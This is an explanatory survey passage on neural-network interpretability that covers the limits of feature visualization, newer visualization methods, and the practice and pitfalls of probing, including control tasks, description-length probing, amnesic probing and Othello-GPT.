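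Participants had so far chosen between the most and least activating pictures in all of ImageNet. For two of the networks, the researchers then drew the test pictures from around the 99th percentile of activation and kept the same reference images. More worryingly, scores with optimized images fell almost to chance, and scores with photographs also dropped sharply. The units' activations tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top, so nothing suggested that the slightly weaker pictures excited the units in a different way. The label "example neuron" in the previous section had a similar limit, since it fitted only that neuron's higher activations.

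### Comparing a visualization with photographs, layer by layer

Visualizations can also be tested without human participants. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, checked whether a network processes optimized images the same way as photographs. They used the output units of InceptionV1 because each stands for a known class. If an image optimized for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units in the layers before the output as photographs of cats do.

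For each layer, they measured the similarity between two images by the rank correlation of their activations, which is high when the same units are the most active in both. They then rescaled the result, which amounts to computing

$$s = \frac{r_{\text{vis}} - r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{other}}}$$

where $r_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between a class's visualization and its photographs, $r_{\text{same}}$ is the average between photographs of the same class, and $r_{\text{other}}$ is the average between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the visualization resembles photographs of cats as closely as they resemble each other. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does.

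The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some mismatch in the earliest layers is harmless, because an optimized image can have different fine textures from a photograph and still show a cat. A mismatch in the middle layers is harder to dismiss, because Olah and colleagues describe some of these layers as responding to complex patterns and parts of objects.

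Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the output units of one network and one visualization method. The check also compares whole layers, so it includes differences that may not affect the class unit, such as those caused by the background. Still, the check takes little compute, and a new method ought to pass it. Passing wouldn't prove a method reliable, because two images can produce similar activations in a layer for different reasons.

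The same researchers showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualizations.

### What a maximum reveals about a function

A better search would not solve the whole problem. A unit computes a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into an activation $f(x)$. At best, feature visualization finds the images that give the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. Geirhos and colleagues asked how well anyone could predict $f(x)$ for other images from this information.

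To see the difficulty, imagine that an image is a single number, its brightness, between 0 and 1. Then draw three graphs, each made of straight segments and each climbing from 0 to 1:

| Brightness | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late rise | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1 |
| Steady rise | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Early rise | 0 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1 |

For all three functions, feature visualization shows that activation is highest at brightness 1 and lowest at brightness 0. Yet a brightness of 0.5 produces almost no activation in the first function and almost the maximum in the third. Guessing an activation of 0.5 at that brightness would be wrong by 0.45 in both cases. The error approaches 0.5 as the steep parts of the functions get steeper.

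A person who always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation can never be wrong by more than half the range:

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

According to the theorem, no way of using the visualization can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, or even a correct answer about whether $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function never decreases or that it consists of straight pieces does not help, since both are true of all three functions in the table.

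Even if we knew that the function was linear, two points would be enough to determine it only if it had a single input, and an image has thousands. With two inputs between 0 and 1, for example, the functions $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$ are both lowest at $(0,0)$ and highest at $(1,1)$, yet at $(1,0)$ the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1.

The theorem is about guarantees, so visualizations can still be useful for many actual units. The 82% score suggests they are useful at the extremes. The theorem also assumes that we know only a unit's maximum and minimum, but researchers can usually measure its activation on as many other images as they like.

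### Convincing patterns in random directions

Real examples can mislead too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences through the language model BERT, drawn from Quora questions, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given direction in the final layer, they took the ten sentences from one collection that lay furthest along it, and annotators noted any pattern the sentences shared. The annotators did not know whether they were seeing these top examples or ten random sentences.

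Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for 25 single coordinates, which the paper calls neurons, and in 82% of the sets for 33 random directions. They both found one in 14% of the 29 sets of random sentences.

The patterns also changed with the source of the text. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora asked about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from the novels were about people taking out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the layout of BERT's activation space, where sentences on similar subjects lie close together and each source occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to have something in common.

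Shi and colleagues note that the paper reports no confidence intervals, although the gap between 14% and 80% is very large. A more important limit is that these coordinates belong to BERT's residual stream, where there is little reason to expect the axes to be special. Neurons in an MLP layer, or channels in an image network, may still be more meaningful than random directions. Even so, the result shows that a coherent set of top examples is weak evidence for what a unit represents. Testing a description on several datasets partly addresses this problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues did something similar with word counts, they found some directions along which a word became steadily more or less common in all four datasets.

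### More natural images

Some newer methods try to make optimized images behave more like photographs. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, gave up maximizing the activation. They start with a set of reference photographs, either from the chosen class or cropped to patches that strongly excite the chosen unit. They then search for an image that produces a similar distribution of activations in several layers. For each channel, the method sorts the activations in the new image's map from lowest to highest, does the same for the reference photographs, and minimizes the squared differences:

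$$L = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(z_{c,(i)} - \bar{z}_{c,(i)}\big)^2$$

Here $z_{c,(i)}$ is the $i$-th lowest of the $D$ activations in channel $c$, and $\bar{z}_{c,(i)}$ is the average of the corresponding values in the photographs. Because sorting discards positions, the image does not have to copy the layout of any photograph. But if a fur channel is normally active over a fifth of the picture, an image covered in fur is penalized. For units inside the network, the method also weights each activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target. This helps keep the grass behind a bird out of a beak detector's image.

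In a user study, 58 participants rated how well images fitted a class name and how well images for inner units matched the photographs that activated those units. They also described images in their own words, without hints. On all three tasks, VITAL did better than the other methods, including MACO, the method from the previous section that fixes the spectrum. VITAL also did better in a second, simpler user study.

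These results show that VITAL's images are easier to recognise. They are weaker evidence that the images are more accurate, because VITAL fits them to real photographs, and in one task the participants judged how well the images matched photographs. Unlike the participants in Borowski and colleagues' study, they did not have to predict a unit's response to a new picture in any of the three tasks. Like MACO, VITAL may miss a unit's response to something missing from its reference photographs.

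*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* explains why the strongest image is rarely a typical one. A similar thing happens with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The single most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, but an actual run will have about 600. The researchers' method, EnergyDPS, therefore generates a range of images instead of searching for a peak. It draws them from the distribution

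$$q(x) \propto p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of a natural image, which a diffusion model approximates, $s(x)$ is the activation, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the method favours high activations.

The researchers tested EnergyDPS on 100 latents that a sparse autoencoder variant learned from the vision model DINOv3. Four people rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning. EnergyDPS scored 2.92 and MACO 1.92, at similar levels of activation. This was only a pilot study, and the researchers acknowledge that EnergyDPS has a similar weakness.

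### The strongest image and the clearest one

Researchers rarely know in advance what a visualization should show. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, Bladon and Bent (2026) found a case where neuroscience supplies an answer. They used TRIBE v2, a network that predicts activity across the human brain from what a person sees and hears, and optimized still images for seven brain regions, with five random starts for each.

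The images for the early visual areas showed small edges, and the patterns grew larger for later areas, as expected. The images for a region that responds to faces contained eyes, noses and mouths. But for a region that responds to places, the method produced only straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to interpret as buildings or scenes.

The optimized face image had a predicted activation of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one photograph of a face that they tried. But the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so they recommend running the search several times and choosing a representative image by eye. One risk is that people will tend to choose the image that looks most like what they expected. The relationship between activation and ease of interpretation may differ between kinds of input, since in the ADAPT experiments on text, prompts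 with higher activations were generally easier to interpret.

All of these activations are TRIBE v2's predictions, so they show what the network has learned about the brain, not how a brain would respond. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) used a different model to optimize images, showed some of them to people in a brain scanner, and reported that such images can modulate real brain responses.

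### Visualizations as a source of hypotheses

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in *Feature Visualization* that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and recommended combining it with other tools. The following year, Google Research's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* acknowledged that the earlier images had not shown how neurons affect what the network does. It combined feature visualization with other techniques for tracing a decision. For example, it could show a network detecting a floppy ear, and how this raised the probability of "Labrador retriever" or "beagle".

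Real images can provide one such check. In the diffusion model from the previous section, Szokalski and Modrzejewski found a latent, 10331, whose optimized images showed a human figure at two of the three time steps they examined. The real images that activated it also contained human figures. At the third time step, the optimized images were plain, and the activation reached only 1.8, compared with 6.7 at its strongest. Plain images like these are hard to interpret because the latent may do something else at that step or the search may have failed.

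Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualizations to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it. If an optimized image suggests that a unit detects fur, a researcher can collect photographs with and without fur, including some that activate the unit only moderately, and check whether the unit responds more strongly to the ones with fur. For a few units, such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1, researchers have also checked the explanation against the weights.

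## How a probe reads a property from activations

Probing tests whether a small model, the probe, can predict a chosen property from a layer's activations. It starts with the property, whereas feature visualization starts with a unit and looks for whatever activates it. A good probe score is evidence that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it.

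Language researchers often call this method diagnostic probing, and the probe a diagnostic classifier. They use it to find out which linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech, a network has learned. Neuroscientists had already fitted linear classifiers to brain scans to infer what information the brain represents at a given moment. As *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out, each point in such a scan averages the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, whereas researchers can record every activation in a network exactly.

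### The procedure

*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) contains a typical example. The researchers gave language models lists of 20 statements about which object was in which lettered box. They wanted to know whether the activations for each box contained its position in the list. The steps were:

1. Choose a property and label the inputs. Here the label was the box's position, from 1 to 20.
2. Run the network with its weights fixed and record the activation vector at one layer. The researchers took the 1,280 numbers in the residual stream as it entered layer 15 of 30, at the token for the box's letter.
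3. Fit a small classifier that predicts the label from the vector. They used 1,000 lists, which gave 20,000 labelled vectors.
4. Test the classifier on held-out data, in this case another 1,000 lists. Guessing would be right 5% of the time.

They repeated the procedure eight times with fresh lists to see how much the accuracy varied. They also shuffled the objects between positions so that a probe could not work out the position from the object. This study probed one layer that was already of interest, but many studies add a fifth step, which is to repeat the procedure at every layer.

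How well a probe works can depend on how the property is labeled. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear probes work far better when the labels are "my piece" and "your piece" than when they are "black" and "white". With text, researchers must also choose which token's activation vector to probe, because each token has its own. Some average the vectors over the whole text instead.

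### Logistic regression

The most common probe is logistic regression. For a property that is either present ($y_i = 1$) or absent ($y_i = 0$) in input $i$, it turns the activation vector $h_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \sigma(w \cdot h_i + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Training finds the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimize

$$L(w, b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

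The first part is small when the probe gives the correct labels a high probability. An example adds 0.11 to it if the correct label gets a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gets 0.1. The second part discourages large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. When a layer has more dimensions than there are training examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. A probe should therefore be judged only by its accuracy on held-out data.

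For more than two classes, the probe computes a score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities as an image classifier does. The training problem is convex whether there are two classes or more, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. The result still depends on choices researchers make. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the strength of the penalty, the optimizer, when training stops, how classes of unequal size are handled, and how the data is split.

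### Simpler and more complex probes

A probe can also do without training. If $\mu^+$ is the average activation vector of the inputs that have the property and $\mu^-$ is the average of those that don't, the difference between them is a direction:

$$w = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. It works particularly well with matched pairs, such as a sentence and its negation, because what the two share cancels out. Shi and colleagues note that averages miss any property that changes only the spread of the activations.

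Another kind of probe is limited to a few neurons. If a probe that uses one neuron does almost as well as a probe that uses all of them, the information is concentrated in that neuron. An ordinary linear probe, by contrast, may combine weak signals from the whole layer. A study of the Pythia language models used this method to look for neurons that detect particular properties.

A probe with a hidden layer can find properties that no single direction separates. Suppose a layer stores "French" and "poetry" along two directions, and the label is 1 if a text has exactly one of the two properties. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but a probe with a small hidden layer can classify all four. The network itself may never have combined the two features, however, because the probe can do so on its own. Barez and colleagues therefore advise caution when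 a hidden-layer probe succeeds and a linear one fails. Control tasks, which test how well a probe can fit arbitrary labels, are one way to investigate.

### The best predictor and the direction of the feature

The weights of a linear probe form a direction in activation space, but that direction is not always the feature, as an example with a two-neuron layer shows.

Suppose two neurons have average activations of $(1, 0)$ on inputs with a property and $(-1, 0)$ on inputs without it. The two classes are equally common. Within each class, both activations follow a normal distribution with variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The second neuron is useless by itself because its activations have the same distribution in both classes.

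If $\Sigma$ is the table of variances and covariances within a class, a probe with direction $w$ and its threshold at zero has accuracy

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot \mu^+}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}\right), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The mean-difference direction, $(1, 0)$, gives $\Phi(1)$, or about 84%. The direction $(1, -0.8)$ gives

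$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - 1.28 + 0.64}}\right) = \Phi(1.67) \approx 95\%$$

The second neuron helps because the two neurons share most of their random variation. On an input that has the property, this variation might lower both activations by 1.5, to $(-0.5, -1.5)$. The first neuron alone then gives $-0.5$, which is the wrong answer. The better probe computes $-0.5 + 0.8 \times 1.5 = 0.7$, which is right. In effect, it uses the second neuron to estimate the shared variation and subtracts it.

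But adding the property to an input changes only the first neuron's average activation. In the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, the property's direction is $(1, 0)$, about 39 degrees from the direction that best predicts it. Anyone who took the probe's weights as the feature's direction would wrongly conclude that the second neuron represents it too.

In general, the best linear direction under these assumptions is $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$, the direction given by linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction if the data are unlimited and $\Sigma$ is the same in both classes.

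Brain researchers already knew of this problem. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes one sensor that picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat and another that picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first, so both sensors get equally strong weights. A surgeon who used those weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue. The paper's remedy is to multiply the classifier's weights by the covariance matrix of the data. In the two-neuron example, this turns $(1, -0.8)$ back into a multiple of $(1, 0)$.

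In language models, quite different directions can classify a property about equally well. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) used trained probes and directions computed from contrasting examples to classify three kinds of failure on medical tasks. The two sets of directions were roughly 57 to 77 degrees apart, but their accuracies were 51.2% and 51.5%, compared with about a third for guessing. Garg and colleagues show that, in theory, the direction that represents a feature and the direction that reads it can be almost at right angles, but not if both vectors must have lengths close to one.

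The mean difference is therefore often a better estimate of the feature's direction, and in Marks and Tegmark's causal tests it generally had more effect on the model's output. But if the French texts in a dataset are mostly about food, the mean difference will include food as well as French.

### How readability changes with depth

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout a network to take measurements without affecting it. They probed image classifiers for the classes the networks had learned to recognise.

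One of these was ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers and was pretrained on ImageNet. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel's map to one number. They then fitted a linear probe after every block and measured its error rate on validation images. The error rate was 94% after the first block, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. It rose only once, by one percentage point. Later blocks have more channels, which gives their probes more inputs, but the error rate also fell between blocks with the same number of channels.

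It may seem odd that later layers do better, since each block computes its output entirely from the output of the one before. If $I$ measures how much information an activation vector contains about the label $y$, then

$$I(y; h_{k+1}) \leq I(y; h_k)$$

so no block can add information about the class. What improves is the form of the information. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same photograph printed as raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but nobody could read it in time to escape the lion. A linear probe measures how easily a simple classifier can use what a layer contains, and so a poor score does not show that the information is missing.

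They also probed a small handwritten-digit network before training. Its random layers reduced the probes' test error from 8% to 2%, and most of the improvement came from the first ReLU. High probe accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network learned a property during training, unless accuracy is much lower on an untrained network.

Probes can also reveal faults that a network's overall error would not. Alain and Bengio built a 128-layer network with a shortcut around the first half. The network could learn to classify digits, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half.

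### Finding syntax trees

Some properties need more than one label per word. For example, a dependency parse tree links each word to the words that depend on it. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's introduction to the method, uses the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". One link joins "chef" to "was", but "store", which is right next to "was", is four links away from it.

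Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether the language models ELMo and BERT contain entire trees of this kind. Their probe is a matrix $B$ that transforms the activation vectors of the words. Training adjusts $B$ so that the squared distance between two transformed words matches $d_T(i,j)$, the number of links between them:

$$\min_B \sum_{s} \frac{1}{|s|^2} \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_T(i,j) - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \Big|$$

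Here $s$ runs over the training sentences and $|s|$ is the number of words in each. Hewitt and Manning used squared distances because they worked better in practice, but they also suit trees geometrically. If every link is a step of length one at right angles to all the others, two words four links apart have a distance of 2, by Pythagoras' theorem, and a squared distance of 4, which equals the number of links.

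To turn the distances into a tree, the method joins all the words using the set of links with the smallest total distance. Hewitt and Manning fitted the probe to sentences from the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed English text, and counted the share of correct links on held-out sentences:

| What the tree is built from | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without context | 26.8% |
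| A simple chain joining each word to the next | 48.9% |
| The embeddings, averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% |
| The embeddings, passed through an untrained layer | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

The untrained layer is the most useful comparison because it has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but has learned nothing. The 17-point gap between them suggests that training made the trees much easier to read. The matrix $B$ needed at most 64 to 128 output dimensions, although the vectors have 768 or 1,024, so the trees seem to occupy a fairly small part of the activation space.

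The distances do not give the direction or grammatical type of each link. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) extends the probe to recover both. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) found that a simple parser recovered more links than the structural probe in seven of nine languages. In English, the difference was 11.1 percentage points. Hewitt and Manning had expected that other probes could parse better, since theirs tests only the strict claim that distances match the tree. The score of 82.5% therefore supports that claim and is not a limit on how much syntax BERT contains.

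### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark examined whether large language models represent the truth of a statement along a direction. They ran LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on sets of simple statements about city locations, the meanings of Spanish words, and which of two numbers is larger. In some sets, every statement contained "not". They recorded the residual stream at the punctuation mark that ended each statement, trained probes on one or two sets, and tested them on others.

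This change of subject matters because a probe trained only on cities might detect something simpler than truth, such as how closely two words are associated. The close association between "Paris" and "France" is a good clue that "The city of Paris is in France" is true, but it is misleading when the statement contains "not". In one layer of the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the direction that separated true from false negated statements.

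Training probes on statements together with their opposites made them more accurate on other subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained only on number comparisons, with both "larger" and "smaller", correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. This held for logistic regression, the mean difference and a third method that needs no truth labels.

The probes might still have detected how probable the text was. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of text that made no factual claims. On collections where true statements tended to be improbable, these probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones. The models' activations therefore contain something more closely related to truth than plausibility is. It could be a related property, such as being commonly believed, since all the statements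 were simple and uncontroversial.

### Reading a curve of accuracy by layer

Researchers can probe every layer and plot accuracy against depth. The curve shows where the property becomes readable, where it is most readable, and whether it fades. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) summarises such curves for two-class properties using the first layer to reach 60% accuracy, the layer with the highest accuracy, and the share of layers that reach 60%.

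In ResNet-50, readability improved up to the final layer, as expected, because that layer has to separate the same classes that the probes predict. In language models, readability often peaks earlier. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that accuracy for sentiment and political perspective peaks in the middle layers. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a similar pattern for truth, which a linear probe could read well in the early to middle layers but not later. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the middle layers had higher average accuracy across a range of tasks than the last layer in every large language model tested, so probing only the last layer would underestimate what these models contain. The best depth was around 70% of the way through Qwen3 models and 50% through Llama 3 and Gemma 3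 models.

When a probe's accuracy falls from one layer to the next, the network may have discarded the information or put it into a form that a linear probe can't read. When accuracy rises at one token, attention may have moved the information there from another token. Small differences between neighbouring layers may come from the choice of examples, so Barez and colleagues recommend looking at the trend across layers as well as the peak, and repeating the analysis with different random seeds and data splits.

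## What a successful probe shows and what it does not

A high probe score can mislead in two ways. The probe may have learned the task from its own training labels, relying little on how the network organises its activations. Or the activations may contain information that the network never uses. Researchers address the first problem with better baselines, and the second by changing the activations and measuring the effect on the output.

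### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from the first layer of ELMo. For comparison, they created a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random and using that tag for every occurrence of the word. "Dog" might always be an adverb, for example. No rule of grammar predicts these tags, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag.

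Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on the real tags, but it could memorise most of the random tags, so its high score is weaker evidence about what ELMo encodes. The linear probe also memorised many of them. Shrinking the hidden layer made the larger probes more selective, but dropout, the most popular way to limit a probe, did not do so reliably.

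Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). The probes may have been more accurate on the first layer only because words are easier to identify there, and many words nearly always have the same part of speech.

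Researchers still use control tasks, and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation vector from a model's step-by-step reasoning would have the desired effect when copied into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among vectors from the same position. The paper measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

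A poor selectivity score is harder to interpret. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could be responsible for success on the random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its prompting-based probe reached 74% on random tags, which made it look unselective, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. One possible reason is that activations contain the word's identity, which some kinds of probe may find more easily than others.

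### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how hard a probe has to work for its accuracy. Imagine a sender who knows the activation vectors and their labels, and a receiver who knows only the vectors. The question is how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. In one version, the online code, they proceed as follows:

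1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any help from a probe. With 45 tags, each label costs $\log_2 45$, or about 5.5 bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on those labels.
3. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 1 bit at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits at 0.99.
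4. Both sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, and repeat until the receiver has all the labels.

Suppose there are $K$ possible labels and the sender divides the examples into blocks $B_1, \dots, B_m$, the first of which has $n_1$ labels. If $q_b$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the blocks before $B_b$ gives to the correct label, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{m} \sum_{j \in B_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_b(j)}$$

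The code is short if the probe learns the task from few examples, which should happen when the activations have a clear structure that matches the labels.

Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a large probe. On ELMo's word embeddings, the real tags took 173 kilobits to transmit and the random ones 302. Accuracy alone would have suggested that the embeddings represent the random tags better, because the probe scored 96.3% on those and 93.7% on the real ones. In the first layer, the difference in kilobits was larger, with 96 for the real tags and 515 for the random ones.

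A second version of the method includes the length of the description of the probe's weights, and removes neurons that help too little to justify the added length. The probe began with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. For the first layer of ELMo, it shrank to 55 and 35 neurons on the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 on the random ones. The two versions gave closely matching results. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the design of the probe. On the word embeddings, accuracy ranked the real and random tasks wrongly in eight of ten designs, while description length ranked them correctly in all ten.

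### The argument that activations add no information

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection. A language model computes its activations $R$ from the sentence $S$ alone. By the same rule that stops later layers of an image classifier from adding information about the class, $R$ cannot contain more information about a property $T$ than $S$ does. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is very likely when activations are long lists of real numbers. In that case, someone with unlimited skill could work out the sentence from the activations, so no information is lost either, and the two amounts are equal:

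$$I(T; R) = I(T; S)$$

If probing is meant to measure information, we therefore know before we start that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. The best probe is then the most accurate one, however complex, because it gives the closest estimate. Pimentel and colleagues saw no reason to penalise a probe for memorising, since learning a language also involves a lot of memorising.

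Their experiments compared a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. In theory, BERT's activations must contain at least as much information about parts of speech as fastText's vectors. Yet the estimated amount was higher for BERT in only five languages, and in Turkish it was lower by 4.2% of the total uncertainty about the part-of-speech tags. With limited data, even powerful probes had failed to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

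Pimentel and colleagues concluded that future work should focus on how easily a probe can extract a property. This seems right, and it still gives researchers much of what they want from probing. A sentence in principle contains the information needed to work out its parse tree, but a network's next layer can use the tree immediately only if the activations represent it in a simple form. Researchers can measure this ease by description length or, more crudely, by restricting the probe to a linear function.

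The argument also suggests a useful baseline, which is to see how well a simple description of the input predicts the property. The independent researcher Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this the floor. The ceiling is the best score anyone could get from the full input, and a probe's score becomes

$$U = \frac{s_{\text{probe}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

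Garg applied this to published probes that read the coordinates of places from Llama-2's activations when the model processes their names. Short runs of letters in the names explained 61% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, presumably because place names in one region tend to look alike. The probes still recovered much of the remaining variation. For places in New York City, the letters explained 33% of the variation and the probes between 22% and 36%, so there was no good evidence that the model has a map of the city. Other published probes read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94% to 98% accuracy, but a classifier that counted words and phrases in the conversation did about as well. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the result doesn't settle whether the model represents them.

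### Removing a property

None of these baselines tests whether the network uses what the probe reads. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting a property from BERT's activations just before the model predicts each word. They trained a linear probe for the property, with weights $w$, and removed the part of every activation vector that lay along its direction:

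$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

One round of removal is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the property along another direction. So they repeated the process until a linear probe did barely better than always guessing the most common label. For properties with many labels, each round removed several directions. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

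BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The results were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | Words correct after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
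| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The part-of-speech results are good evidence that BERT uses this information, because removing it did far more damage than random removal. A probe could read the starts and ends of phrases well, but removing that information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small sample.

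The result for grammatical relations is much less convincing, because the procedure removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, which leaves little information of any kind. Elazar and colleagues also retrained the final step with the deleted property supplied as an extra input. Word prediction recovered almost fully for the other properties but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so the procedure had removed other information too.

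A model may use a property even if removing it does no damage. BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer needed them. In this experiment, BERT could also see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, a little more than random removal did.

### Othello-GPT

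Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers moved from a probe to a causal test. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The colour of the disc on a square can therefore depend on many earlier moves.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made of random legal moves. The network received each game as a list of squares, such as "C4", and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it there was a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorization could not explain this, because a version trained without the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still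 made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on ordinary games.

Li and colleagues then probed for the state of each square, which could be black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time on the trained network and about 27% of the time on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained network's seventh layer, but about 26% of the time on the random network, so the probes were not just computing the board from the moves themselves.

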